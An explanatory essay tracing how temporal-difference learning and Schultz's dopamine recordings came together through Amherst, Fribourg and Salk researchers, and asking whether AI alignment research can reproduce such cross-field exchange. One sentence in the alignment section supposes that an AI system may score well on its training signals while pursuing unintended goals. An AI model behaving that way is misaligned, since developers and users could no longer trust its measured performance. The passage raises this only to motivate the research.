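# How institutions connected reinforcement learning and neuroscience, and whether AI alignment can repeat it

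## What did reinforcement learning and neuroscience exchange?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as a program, a robot or an animal, learns from rewards and by trial which actions bring the most reward over time. Neuroscience is the study of nervous systems, including how they change with experience. Both fields study learning from reward, and in the 1990s researchers found that they shared a piece of mathematics. Computer scientists had devised a quantity called the temporal-difference error, which a program could use to correct its own predictions of reward. Dopamine neurons, midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine widely in the brain, fire in brief bursts and pauses that closely resemble that quantity.

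Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the algorithm at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, years before experiments revealed the matching pattern in dopamine neurons, and they knew nothing then about the relevant properties of those cells. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, calls the match an "unplanned correspondence".

### Value and the temporal-difference error

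A reinforcement learning program learns by trying actions and seeing what reward follows, whereas much of machine learning trains programs on examples that include the right answer. The reward often comes late. In chess, it comes with the win, perhaps forty moves after the move that decided the game, so it is a poor guide to any one move. *A Rewarding Line of Work*, in Communications of the ACM, uses chess to explain the solution. At each step, the program predicts the final result and treats a rise in the prediction as an immediate reward.

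What the program predicts is called value. The value of a state (a board position, say, or the moment after a light comes on) is the total reward the agent can expect from that state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Niv, in *Reinforcement learning in the brain*, gives the example of a rat in an unfamiliar arena: the value of each spot is the average total reward the rat could expect if it started from there. Correct values are consistent with one another. The value of a state equals the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value expected of the state that comes after it. Where the estimates are wrong the two sides tend to disagree, and the size of the disagreement on a given step is the temporal-difference (TD) error:

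δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

Here δ (delta) is the error and r is the reward that arrives on this step. V(current state) is the learner's estimate of the value of the state it is leaving, and V(next state) is its estimate for the state it is entering. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At 1 a distant reward counts as much as an immediate one; at 0 only the immediate reward counts. After each step the learner shifts its estimate for the state it has just left by some fraction of the error. That fraction is the learning rate, α (alpha):

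new V(current state) = old V(current state) + αδ

A positive error means things went better than the learner predicted, so the estimate goes up, and a negative error lowers it. Temporal-difference learning repeats this procedure over many steps. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, a 1997 review in *Science* by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, explains why this is convenient. The learner doesn't have to wait for all of a trial's rewards, or remember in the meantime which predictions need fixing, because everything in the formula is available one step later.

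Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable moment and a reward of 1 follows it, with γ = 1 and α = 0.5. The value of the state before the light stays at 0, because most moments of waiting do not lead straight to a light and so do not predict reward. The state after the reward also has a value of 0, because the trial ends there. The value of the light starts at 0, because the learner begins with no expectations.

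On trial 1, the light comes on and the error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the reward arrives, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that is added to the value of the light, which rises to 0.5. On trial 2, the light itself produces an error, because the learner has moved from a state worth 0 to a state worth 0.5. The reward then produces an error of only 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and half of that raises the value of the light to 0.75. Trial 3 follows the same steps.

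| Trial | Value of the light at the start | Error at the light | Error at the time of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After learning, reward given | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After learning, reward omitted | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The value of the light approaches 1 but never reaches it, though after ten trials it is above 0.999. By then the error has moved from the reward to the light. If the reward then does not arrive, the error at that moment is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

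The column for the light distinguishes TD learning from an older psychological model, the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, in which animals also learn from surprise. With the same learning rate, the older model gives the same figures in the last column. But it computes one error for a whole trial, so it has no error at the light and cannot represent when in the trial a reward should come. Niv adds that it cannot explain second-order conditioning, in which a cue acquires value because it predicts another cue. Her everyday example is money, which people value for what it leads to. TD learning needs no extra rule for this, because a rise in predicted reward adds to the error just as a reward does.

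In the example, the reward follows the light in a single step, but in a laboratory the gap may be a second or more. The model in the 1997 review covers this gap with a separate internal signal for each moment since the cue. Each signal has its own adjustable prediction, and the error moves back through them over repeated trials. In the review's simulation, two cues came at time steps 10 and 20 and the reward at step 60. With training, the error moved from step 60 to step 10, the time of the earliest cue. Schultz and colleagues conceded that almost nothing was known about how a brain might keep such a record of elapsed time, so this part of the model was an assumption.

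### Three patterns in the recordings

The recordings came from Wolfram Schultz's laboratory at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, which measured the activity of single dopamine neurons in alert monkeys. In one task, a monkey received a drop of fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. The review presents three patterns from the same neuron, each with a counterpart in the table above.

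Before the monkey had learned the task, the neuron fired a burst just after the juice arrived. This matches trial 1, where the error is 1 at the reward and 0 at the light. After training, the neuron fired the burst at the light and did not respond to the juice, as in the row for completed learning. When the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neuron still fired at the light, but its activity fell below its normal rate at the time when the juice should have come, which corresponds to the error of −1.

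The pause is the most telling of the three. A cell that only responded to pleasant things would not change its firing when no juice came. This one went quiet more than a second after the light, with no outside event to mark the moment, so its firing must have depended on some prediction of when the juice was due. Because a neuron cannot fire at a negative rate, the firing rate in the model is the TD error plus a steady background rate, and a negative error appears as a dip below that background.

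The neuron's responses match the worked example in sign and timing, though the example's units are arbitrary. The figure shows one neuron, but Schultz and colleagues report such responses in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. Air puffs to the hand and drops of saline in the mouth did not cause the same bursts, which suggested that the signal was about reward in particular and left open how the brain learns from punishment. Two of the three people who wrote the review had helped to propose the theory it favours, so it presents the case as advocates see it. The case was still a good one, because a single formula accounted for three responses that otherwise seem unrelated.

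Recordings of this kind cannot show whether the bursts cause learning or only accompany it. Sutton and Barto describe a later experiment in which researchers used light to trigger dopamine bursts in rats just when an expected reward failed to come. The rats kept responding when they would ordinarily have begun to give up. This supports the idea that the bursts cause learning, but Sutton and Barto add that it does not show that the natural signal is specifically a TD error.

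### What counts as exchange

It is hard to say what would disprove a claim that two fields influenced each other, so this section counts an exchange as two-way only if each field changes what the other does. Borrowing a metaphor is not enough, as when an engineer calls a program "brain-like" but builds what he would have built without neuroscience.

Evidence that neuroscience gained from reinforcement learning would be an experiment or analysis that nobody would have designed without the algorithm. The 1997 review supplies candidates. If a monkey is trained on a sequence of one light, a second light and then a reward, the theory predicts that the neurons will come to respond only to the first light. If the second light is then omitted on some trial, their activity should dip when it would have appeared. Without the theory, researchers would have little reason to look for this dip. The formalism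 also suits the way laboratories work. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) observes that experiments commonly consist of repeated trials in a controlled environment, which is the sort of problem that reinforcement learning describes most simply.

The test for neuroscience's influence on machine learning has to be stricter. A finding or conjecture about brains must have changed the design of an algorithm, and machine-learning researchers must have kept the change because it helped with their own problems. Sutton and Barto give an early example, the eligibility trace, which is a short-lived record of recent activity that determines which connections a later error signal will change. It began as a conjecture about synapses, the junctions between neurons, and became one of the basic mechanisms of reinforcement learning.

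By these tests, the dopamine finding is only half of an exchange. In the 1990s, the TD algorithm, an idea from computer science with roots in animal psychology, changed how neuroscientists read their data, but recordings from dopamine neurons had played no part in its development. The 1997 review traces the algorithm to data on how animals behave. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, also credited observations from psychology with prompting Barto and Sutton's work when it honoured them. In the same announcement, it remarked that a technology partly inspired by neuroscience "has returned the favor". This is partly right, but it conflates psychology's contribution with neuroscience's.

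Distributional reinforcement learning, which learns the whole spread of possible rewards and not only their average, was another substantial contribution from reinforcement learning to neuroscience. Lowet, Zheng and colleagues report in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning in the Brain* that it greatly improved the performance of artificial agents on benchmark tasks and offers a way to interpret differences in how dopamine neurons signal errors.

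Sutton and Barto's book gives a small but clearer example of neuroscience contributing to reinforcement learning. When a reward came early, dopamine neurons did not show the later dip that the simplest TD model predicts, and in 2008 Sutton and two colleagues found that a different representation of time fitted the recordings better. The brain data changed a computer scientist's model of animal learning, but did not give engineers a better method. Niv suggests that neuroscience can also help the theory when different learning processes may lead to the same choices, because neural recordings can help determine which process an animal is using.

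### Who counts as dual-trained

This kind of exchange needs dual-trained researchers, people who can do publishable work in both machine learning and neuroscience. The best evidence of dual training is a record of publications in each field's journals and conferences, where specialists judge the work by their own standards. Degrees are weaker evidence. Peter Dayan, who co-wrote the 1997 review with two others, took his doctorate under supervisors in informatics and physics, according to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *Edinburgh alumnus wins 2017 Brain Prize* (2017). His publications are better evidence of his work in both fields. In 1992 he published a paper in *Machine Learning* that bears on when TD predictions converge to the true values, and in 1996 he co-wrote a paper on dopamine with two others in the *Journal of Neuroscience*.

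Joint papers are weak evidence that any one author understood both fields, because each may have understood only half of the subject. Schultz's name on a review full of equations does not show that he could have derived them, and the collaboration did not require him to. Enthusiasm for the other field is even weaker evidence. Montague, the remaining member of the trio, worked in a neuroscience division at Baylor College of Medicine when he reviewed a book on reinforcement learning and recommended it to anyone interested in the internal representation of goals. His book review shows that he was reading about reinforcement learning, but his 1993 and 1994 papers in the proceedings of a leading machine-learning conference are better evidence that he could work in both fields.

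### Why alignment researchers take an interest

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. This is hard because developers shape a system largely through training signals, and a system may score well on those signals while pursuing something its developers didn't intend.

Reward is one such signal. ACM's announcement notes that ChatGPT's training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements to capture what they expect of the system. Brains are also learning systems shaped by reward, and some alignment researchers study them for that reason. *Big picture of phasic dopamine*, an essay by a researcher who works on controlling artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), begins with the link between dopamine and TD learning. It then suggests that no part of the brain does TD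 learning, and that the brain gets its prediction errors from a separate circuit trained to predict upcoming reward. This is a claim about mechanism, and neuroscientists could test its consequences. The essay ends with lessons for controlling advanced AI.

The case also bears on how to organise research. Interpretability, a part of alignment, explains a trained neural network's behaviour by examining its internal activity. This resembles recording from neurons. If progress in interpretability depends on people who can work in more than one field, it matters how reinforcement learning and neuroscience came to have such people. Much of that history took place in five settings.

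Sources differ on when the link was made. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) points to a 1995 study. Sutton and Barto date the first explicit statement of the hypothesis to 1996, but the 1997 review cites a 1992 conference abstract on the subject by a group that included Dayan, Montague and Terrence Sejnowski. FENS's *The Brain Prize 2017 winners announced* (2017) reports that Dayan recognized the match while he was at the Salk Institute, and that he was director of the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit by the time of the prize.

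| Setting | Dates | Part in the story |
|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts, Amherst | Barto from 1977, Sutton from 1978 | Barto and Sutton developed TD learning |
| University of Fribourg, Switzerland | 1980s to early 1990s | Schultz's laboratory recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys |
| Salk Institute, California | First abstract 1992, full statement 1996 | Dayan, Montague and Sejnowski connected the recordings with the TD error |
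| Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, University College London | Dayan its director in March 2017 | A research unit devoted to computational neuroscience |
| DeepMind, London | Sutton on its staff 2017–2023 | An AI company with a neuroscience team of its own |

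## Where did the learning algorithm and the dopamine recordings come from?

In 1977 the US Air Force began funding a study of learning at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst. The researchers had to decide whether an odd theory about neurons had merit, and their project produced TD learning. The dopamine recordings came from a laboratory that Wolfram Schultz set up the same year at the University of Fribourg, where he wanted to find out why people with Parkinson's disease have trouble starting to move. For more than a decade, neither group drew on the other's results.

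### Klopf's theory and the Air Force contract

The odd theory belonged to A. Harry Klopf, a senior scientist at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. He first set it out in a 1972 monograph, which the Chessprogramming wiki's *A. Harry Klopf* lists as a special report of the Air Force Cambridge Research Laboratories. Biologists commonly held that living things seek equilibrium, or homeostasis, as when a body keeps its temperature within narrow limits. Klopf argued that equilibrium was only a means, and that the real goal was to drive certain internal quantities as high as possible, a condition for which he coined the word heterostasis. He then applied the idea to single neurons, proposing that each one changes its connections to get more of a local equivalent of pleasure and less of a local equivalent of pain.

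In *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a Communications of the ACM interview with Barto and Sutton after their Turing Award, Barto calls this "kind of a crazy idea" because researchers then treated neurons as logic gates, the simple switches of a computer. Sutton recalls that Klopf thought machine learning had shrunk to pattern recognition and lost the idea of an agent that learns, and that Klopf persuaded the Air Force to fund the Amherst work for that reason. Sutton became the project's graduate student through Klopf. He had found Klopf's writings in the library at Stanford and written him a letter. The two met, and Klopf suggested that he apply to Amherst. Sutton and Barto dedicated their textbook to Klopf's memory.

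The project's final report to the Air Force, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981), is the best evidence for who funded the work and when. Barto and Sutton name two sponsors, the Air Force Office of Scientific Research and the Avionics Laboratory at Wright-Patterson, which supported the work through one contract from 1 September 1977 to 31 August 1980. Three Amherst professors, Michael Arbib, William Kilmer and Nico Spinelli, directed it. Klopf signed the report as the Air Force's project engineer, so he was overseeing a test of his own theory. That could have biased the verdict in his favor, but Barto has since written that parts of the theory did not survive the examination.

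Barto joined in 1977 as a postdoctoral researcher with a new doctorate in computer science, and Sutton followed within about a year. In Communications of the ACM's *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes having unusual freedom. The Air Force wanted only annual reports and a final report. He had no faculty meetings and no pressure to publish or go to conferences, and the three professors largely left him and Sutton alone. In the interview, he says he had five years without teaching.

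They weren't isolated, though. Arbib had founded a centre for systems neuroscience at Amherst where computer scientists and engineers mixed with neuroscientists and cognitive scientists. Spinelli was a physician and neurophysiologist, and Kilmer had worked with Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist known for early work on networks of artificial neurons.

In his essay arguing for federal funding of basic research, Barto describes the project as driven purely by curiosity. But according to the foreword Spinelli signed for the 1981 report, the contract's objective was to find out whether goal-seeking elements could serve as parts of machines for image understanding, speech recognition and decision making. The Air Force evidently had uses in mind, even if it didn't ask for a device.

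The support also lasted well beyond the contract. The National Science Foundation later funded the work, and Barto still held grants from both the foundation and the Air Force office in 1991, according to an acknowledgement in Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991). By then Sutton had moved to GTE Laboratories, a telephone company's research arm. The field was unpopular for much of this time. Other researchers seldom cited the papers at first, and Barto told the Daily Hampshire Gazette (2025) that he and Sutton were "kind of in the wilderness".

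### Learning from reward without being told the answer

The project's task was to compare Klopf's ideas with everything earlier researchers had written about learning machines. In a 2019 retrospective for *AI Magazine*, Barto says the first surprise was how little work on trial and error the team found. He says researchers had meant to study it but ended up studying something else. His example is Belmont Farley and Wesley Clark, who in 1954 simulated a network that learned from reward. Their next paper, a year later, was entirely about classifying patterns.

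Barto thinks the word "error" caused some of the confusion. In most machine learning, an error is the gap between the program's answer and the correct one. A reward only rates what happened, without showing what would have been better. Barto and Sutton concluded that machine learning had mostly neglected learning from rewards and that Klopf's ideas were worth pursuing. They took from him the aim of getting as much reward as possible over time.

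A learner with that aim soon has trouble with delayed rewards. Psychologists who studied animals had been working on a related problem for decades.

### The Rescorla–Wagner rule and what TD learning changed

Sutton had a bachelor's degree in psychology, with a minor in computer science. The degree probably made him familiar with the literature on animal learning, which few computer scientists had any reason to read. Barto mentions the degree but doesn't credit TD learning or any other particular idea to it. According to UMass Amherst, Sutton and Barto also consulted John Moore, an expert on animal learning at the university, before they published a paper on expectation and prediction in *Psychological Review* in 1981.

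The theory that mattered most was the model of learning from surprise that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner had published in 1972. It concerns classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue such as a light predicts an outcome such as food. In the notation used earlier for TD learning, the rule is:

change in V(cue) = α × (r − V(all cues present))

Here r is the reward on the trial, V(cue) is the prediction attached to one cue, and V(all cues present) is the sum of the predictions for every cue on that trial. α combines the learning rates for the cue and the reward, which psychologists usually write separately.

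The sum explains a result called blocking, which the psychologist Leon Kamin had reported in the 1960s. Suppose an animal has learned that a light predicts one unit of juice, so the light has a value of 1. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and gives the same juice. The total prediction is 1 + 0 = 1 and the error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the tone gains no value, however often juice follows it. If animals learned only by counting how often two things occur together, the tone would also come to predict juice.

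Sutton and Barto point out in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that two engineers, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, had already described this rule as a way to train networks of simple artificial neurons. Barto and Sutton had noticed the overlap by the 1981 report, which has a section on the "Rescorla-Wagner/Widrow-Hoff predictor" and an appendix that works out how it behaves in the long run.

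TD learning keeps the form of the Rescorla–Wagner rule but, instead of comparing the prediction with the reward alone, first adds γV(next), the discounted prediction for the next moment, to the reward. Suppose a tone with no value yet comes just before a light that already has a value of 1, and no juice arrives between them. With γ = 1, the TD error at that step is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the tone gains value. Without the added term, the error at the same step is 0 − 0 = 0, and the tone gains none. The term expresses the principle Barto describes in the interview when he says the algorithm is "based on animal learning theory, where predictors of reward act as reward themselves".

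Sutton developed the algorithm in his 1984 dissertation. It also had a forerunner in AI, Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts program, which adjusted its evaluation of one board position towards its evaluation of the next. Sutton (1988) calls this the earliest and best-known use of a TD method. Barto says the group did not fully appreciate the connection to Samuel's program at first. He was more surprised to find that TD learning was closely related to dynamic programming, a method the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s to work out the best sequence of decisions by starting from the end.

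Schultz tells this part differently in his autobiography, the Society for Neuroscience's *Wolfram Schultz* (2022). There, Klopf's interest in Bellman's equation seems to come first and lead to TD learning. Barto was there at the time and remembers the link to Bellman as a later discovery, so his version is safer to rely on. It also fits the contents of the 1981 report, which has a long section on classical conditioning and no heading on dynamic programming.

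### A laboratory for Parkinson's disease

Schultz had trained as a physician and then worked in laboratories in Göttingen, Buffalo and Stockholm. In Buffalo he became interested in recording from single neurons while an awake monkey performed a task, and in Stockholm he learned about dopamine. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, and patients find it hard to begin a movement. Schultz therefore planned to record from these neurons in moving monkeys and look for the activity that patients had lost.

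Many well-informed colleagues expected Schultz to find nothing. Patients improve on drugs that restore dopamine, even though a drug cannot reproduce changes that last a fraction of a second. This suggested that the rest of the brain simply needed a supply of dopamine, and that dopamine neurons would fire at much the same rate whatever the animal did. Schultz calls this view "rain on the brain".

He started in an empty room with little money and two skilled technicians from the university workshop. Two researchers in Zurich taught him in a day how to record from a monkey's midbrain. The dopamine neurons there lie about 30 millimetres below the surface of the brain. He made his own electrodes under a microscope and practised for several months on an anaesthetised monkey, until he could recognise these neurons by the shape of their electrical impulses.

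He described his post as "low-level but permanent", and the Swiss National Science Foundation gave him modest and fairly reliable grants. Nobody else was making similar recordings, and hardly anyone at conferences noticed his. He remembers the period as leisurely.

The first results were disappointing. Schultz and his first graduate student, André Ruffieux, found that some dopamine neurons changed their firing when a monkey reached out or moved its mouth, but rarely by more than 20 to 50%. *Science* rejected the paper at once. Mahlon DeLong, a leading authority on how this part of the brain controls movement, then reported no such changes in a more tightly controlled task. Schultz thinks his monkeys had been making large reaches, which used more than 35 muscles, and that the neurons were responding to general exertion. When he used smaller movements, the effect almost disappeared.

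### From the food box to the free juice

Schultz tried something simpler on the advice of the neuroscientist Susan Iversen. He built a small food box with a door that sprang open when he released a cable. The monkey lifted its hand from a key, reached in and took a raisin or a piece of apple. The dopamine neurons fired a short burst less than a tenth of a second after the door opened. Well over half of the dopamine neurons in one part of the midbrain responded this way, as did more than 90% in the neighbouring part. The burst was only a few extra impulses, but so many cells produced it at the same moment that other neurons were likely to register it.

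Schultz published the result in 1986 without knowing what it meant. The burst came when the door opened, before the monkey had the food. It might have reflected surprise, the sight or sound of the door, the start of the reach or the prospect of eating. *Discovering Dopamine's Role in Reward Prediction Error* (Gadye, 2021) quotes him as saying, "we didn't have the right concept for it."

Ranulfo Romo, who had joined the laboratory in 1985, helped him to separate these possibilities. They hid the inside of the box behind a shield and let the monkey reach in from below whenever it liked, so no door opened and the monkey could not see whether there was food. A wire that held the food registered when the monkey touched it. The neurons fired when the monkey touched the food. On occasional trials the box was empty. The monkey made the same movement and touched the same wire, but the neurons either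 did not burst or even fired less. The burst therefore depended on the food, and neither the movement nor the feel of the wire could explain it.

Schultz and Romo published this in 1990. The paper made reward the main subject of the work, against the advice of visiting specialists in movement, who told Schultz that everyone tried to eliminate reward from their data. If the door opened first and prompted the monkey to reach, the neurons fired at the door and no longer at the food. This was puzzling because a cell that signalled reward should have fired at the food both times.

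Tomas Ljungberg arrived in 1987 with experience in training animals, and he wanted a proper conditioning experiment. He and Schultz replaced the food box with the light, lever and juice of the task described earlier. The light meant nothing to the monkey at first, but the neurons began to respond to it at about the time the monkey began to touch the lever, so any cue that predicted reward could make them fire.

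The neurons' response to the juice was already in the recordings, but nobody had looked for it. After a weekend thinking about the problem, Schultz asked Ljungberg whether he had ever lined up the data by when the juice arrived. Ljungberg came back a couple of hours later with data showing the neurons' burst shift from the juice to the light, which the 1997 review would illustrate. Some of Ljungberg's monkeys had learned a longer task, in which one cue told them which lever to use and a second told them to move. In those monkeys, the burst moved from the juice to the second cue and then to the first.

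Schultz and Ljungberg discovered the pause by accident. Late one morning in the summer of 1989, they were tired of searching for another neuron and started telling each other jokes, and they missed the monkey's mistakes. After each mistake, the neuron stopped firing for a couple of hundred milliseconds when the juice failed to arrive. To rule out an effect of the mistake itself, they occasionally withheld the juice after a correct response, and saw the same pause. They found it in every dopamine neuron they recorded during the rest of that day. Schultz then recalled the drop in firing at the empty food box, which he had not taken seriously because the experiment was too loosely controlled.

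Jacques Mirenowicz, a doctoral student from Paris, ran the simplest test. He gave a monkey an unexpected drop of juice, with no cue or task. The neurons responded strongly, so the burst did not require the animal to be learning anything. The common pattern in the findings was that the neurons fired when a reward was unpredicted and paused when a predicted reward did not come. Mirenowicz and Schultz published the result in 1994 in a paper whose title includes the phrase "importance of unpredictability".

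### Coffee with Tony Dickinson

Schultz had a description that fitted his data, but he didn't know why a brain would need such a signal. In 1993 he spent a short sabbatical in Cambridge with Tony Dickinson, a psychologist who had written a book on animal learning theory. They argued about reward every day in the psychology department's coffee room, and Schultz asked him which function of reward might depend on the reward being unpredictable. Dickinson opened an undergraduate textbook to half a page on Rescorla and Wagner's theory that animals learn only from outcomes they have not predicted.

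Schultz was struck by how precisely this matched the neurons he had recorded, but he was also wary. The only error signal neuroscientists then knew of in single neurons concerned movement, and a friend had asked him why anyone would get a reward for making an error. He came to see that this kind of error doesn't have to be a mistake and can be a pleasant surprise.

Dickinson also suggested a test, the blocking experiment, which Schultz's group ran and published in 2001. The monkeys learned that one stimulus predicted juice, and the experimenters then added a second stimulus without changing the juice. The monkeys licked in response to the first stimulus but not the second, and their dopamine neurons also responded only to the first. When juice unexpectedly followed the second stimulus alone, the neurons fired. These results are hard to explain if the neurons merely respond to things that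 have occurred together with juice.

The account of the coffee-room talks comes from Schultz, nearly thirty years later, and Gadye's shorter version also relies on interviewing him. But the title of the 1994 paper supports the claim that he was thinking about unpredictability by then. The talks took place between the 1992 abstract and the full TD account of 1996, so he may not have been the first to connect dopamine with prediction errors. He says he reached the idea through psychology.

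### What each group was missing

The Rescorla–Wagner rule took Schultz only part of the way.

| Fribourg finding | Published | Does the Rescorla–Wagner error account for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons fire at unexpected juice | 1994 | Yes |
| They stop firing at juice once a light predicts it | 1993 | Yes |
| They pause when predicted juice fails to come | 1991 | It gives a negative error, but not the moment of the pause |
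| They fire at the light | 1992 | No, unless this burst is a prediction and not an error |
| With two cues, the burst moves to the earlier one | 1993 | No |

Schultz accepts that a burst of firing in response to a single light could fit the older theory if the neurons signalled predictions at one moment and errors at another. The results of the two-cue task are harder to reconcile with that theory. The second cue still predicted juice as well as before, but the neurons stopped responding to it once an earlier cue predicted it, just as they stopped responding to juice that a cue predicted. TD learning requires this pattern.

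Schultz's lab in Fribourg therefore lacked an equation that Sutton and Barto had published years before. Schultz had studied mathematics alongside medicine at Heidelberg, and he knew some control theory. But the people who helped him with concepts were psychologists and pharmacologists, and he found the 1972 Rescorla-Wagner rule through Dickinson's textbook.

The Amherst researchers had neurophysiologists down the corridor and a theory about neurons to test, but no dopamine recordings to compare with the algorithm. Klopf's theory would not have led them to the dopamine signal. He expected each neuron to pursue its own reward, whereas Schultz found a large population of neurons sending nearly the same message at once. Barto concedes in his retrospective that the dopamine findings do not directly support Klopf's theory.

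Sutton now says that the connection is obvious in retrospect and that it was a huge insight. That seems fairer than Barto's comment in the same interview that it is "really obvious when you see the data". To see the connection, someone had to know the equation before looking at the recordings. Schultz had been looking at the data since the 1980s, and it was not obvious to him.

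## How did Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute connect them?

In the early 1990s, Read Montague and Peter Dayan were postdoctoral researchers in Terrence Sejnowski's laboratory at the Salk Institute, a biological research centre in La Jolla, California. Both had started out as mathematicians. At Salk they put the equation and the recordings together, using dopamine data that Schultz's group had already published.

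### A laboratory that worked on other people's data

Sejnowski had moved from physics into biology himself. On the Salk Institute's podcast *Beyond Lab Walls*, he describes doing a doctorate in theoretical physics at Princeton, where he worked on general relativity and also took classes in biology and psychology. Progress in his part of physics depended on detecting gravitational waves, which took another 40 years. He spent a summer studying neurobiology at Woods Hole, on Cape Cod, and then retrained as an experimenter at Harvard Medical School. In his first job, at Johns Hopkins University, he trained neural networks, including NETtalk, which learned to pronounce written words.

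Sejnowski says that his laboratory at Salk works mainly on computers and studies data from experimental laboratories. Its members have come from neuroscience, cognitive science, physics and philosophy. He is describing his whole time at Salk, not just the years around 1991, but the dopamine work fits the description closely.

Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland, of the University of California, San Diego, published *The Computational Brain* in 1992, while Montague was in the laboratory. A well-known diagram in the book divides the nervous system by size, from molecules up to the whole system. Montague (2018) showed the diagram in *Dorcas Cummings Lecture*, a public talk at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, and then offered another way to divide the problem. A researcher can start from a computation that any animal needs, such as predicting reward, and look for the cells that carry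 it out. Montague and Dayan did roughly this at Salk.

Montague calls Sejnowski's group an "oddball lab" because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute had supported it since, he recalls, about 1989. The institute is a private American charity that usually funds chosen scientists for years at a time. Its money was therefore close to core funding, which a group can spend on more than one project over several years. Montague doesn't explain what difference the money made. A plausible guess is that it let Sejnowski give two postdocs a very open question without first promising a funder an answer.

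The laboratory's work had funders besides Hughes. Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996) set out the dopamine theory in full in *A Framework for Mesencephalic Dopamine Systems Based on Predictive Hebbian Learning*. They credit Hughes and the US National Institute of Mental Health with supporting Sejnowski, and a British research council with supporting Dayan. The laboratory evidently benefited from people who could bring their own funding.

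Francis Crick, who had worked out the structure of DNA with James Watson, was also at Salk and had turned to studying the brain. Rajesh Rao, a postdoc in the laboratory in the late 1990s, remembers that Crick often stopped by. Over afternoon tea in 1998, conversation ranged from the discovery of DNA's structure to arguments about current models of the brain. This is good evidence of the laboratory's habits, but Dayan had left several years earlier, so it would be a stretch to credit Crick with a part in the dopamine theory.

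### Two mathematicians and an assigned problem

Montague describes himself as a "converted applied mathematician". He had taken a neurobiology course at Woods Hole, where Sejnowski had also once spent a summer. Montague's postdoctoral mentors were Sejnowski and Gerald Edelman, a Nobel laureate who had moved from immunology to theories of the brain. Dayan had a mathematics degree from Cambridge. During his doctorate at Edinburgh, he had worked with Chris Watkins, whose 1989 Cambridge thesis introduced the Q-learning algorithm.

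Q-learning estimates how much long-term reward each possible action will bring, so that an agent can choose the best one. In Montague's example, a bug walks out of a cage on a table and later falls off the edge, and Q-learning gradually lowers the estimated value of stepping through the cage door. Dayan worked with Watkins to prove that the estimates converge to the correct values under suitable conditions.

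Dayan continued his theoretical work at Salk. In 1994 he and Sejnowski proved in the journal *Machine Learning* that TD learning converges with probability 1. Sejnowski headed a biology laboratory but also co-wrote papers for machine learning specialists, so Dayan could work in both fields without giving up either.

Montague calls himself and Dayan "littermates" in Sejnowski's "little hovel". He says he arrived at Salk in 1990, and Academia Europaea's *Peter Dayan*, a curriculum vitae, gives 1991 to 1993 for Dayan's time there. Montague remembers that Dayan had "just come to the Salk with me", so one of the dates may be slightly off, or they may have arrived some months apart. Either way, they shared the laboratory for at most about two years.

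Their assignment there was to work out what diffuse ascending systems do. These are groups of neurons in the brainstem whose fibres spread through much of the brain. Dopamine neurons form one such system and serotonin neurons form another. A single dopamine fibre can branch densely across a large area. Anatomists could see this, but it was unclear what information such a cell could usefully send to so many places.

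The 1996 paper builds on a clue from anatomy. Many brain areas send signals to a small group of dopamine neurons, which send nearly the same signal back to many areas. At any moment, then, these neurons can broadcast only a single number that goes up or down. The TD error is also a single number, and every connection that contributes to a prediction needs it.

In Gadye's account, by contrast, Dayan was looking for real-world evidence of the prediction error and found Schultz's data "perfect". Both versions rely on memories more than 25 years old, and both may be true, since Dayan would have arrived with the prediction error in mind. But the first public trace of the work, a 1992 conference abstract with Steven Quartz as first author, favours Montague's version. Its title refers to "expectation learning" and diffuse ascending projections but doesn't mention dopamine. This suggests that the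 researchers began with the assigned question and settled on dopamine as the best example.

### A synapse that learns only from mistakes

Montague and Dayan began with how connections between neurons change. The usual starting point was the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that when one neuron repeatedly helps to make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Events that occur together would then become linked in the brain.

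Montague had long doubted this. In 1984 Eric Kandel and three colleagues tested Hebb's idea in a sea snail that pulls in its gill when something touches it. They found that the mechanism Hebb had proposed was neither necessary nor sufficient for the change they observed. The change required activity in the incoming neuron to coincide with a facilitating input from elsewhere. Montague says the result stuck in his head.

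When Dayan taught him about Q-learning, Montague saw what the further input might carry. In 1993 they published a rule with Sejnowski and Steven Nowlan in which Hebb's kind of learning is "conditional on an incorrect prediction of a reinforcement signal". In the form they used for dopamine three years later, the rule is:

change in connection = α × (activity of the incoming neuron a moment earlier) × δ

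As before, α is the learning rate and δ is the prediction error. Unlike Hebb's rule, this rule leaves the connection unchanged when a reward is fully predicted, however often the two neurons fire together, and weakens it when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

Other neuroscientists had already suggested that diffuse systems might control learning by broadcasting a command to store whatever was going on at the time. In *Predictive Hebbian Learning*, a paper for a 1995 conference on the theory of machine learning, Sejnowski, Dayan and Montague compare this broadcast to a "print now" command. They argue that a prediction error is more powerful. A print command determines only when a connection changes, whereas an error also determines the direction and amount of the change.

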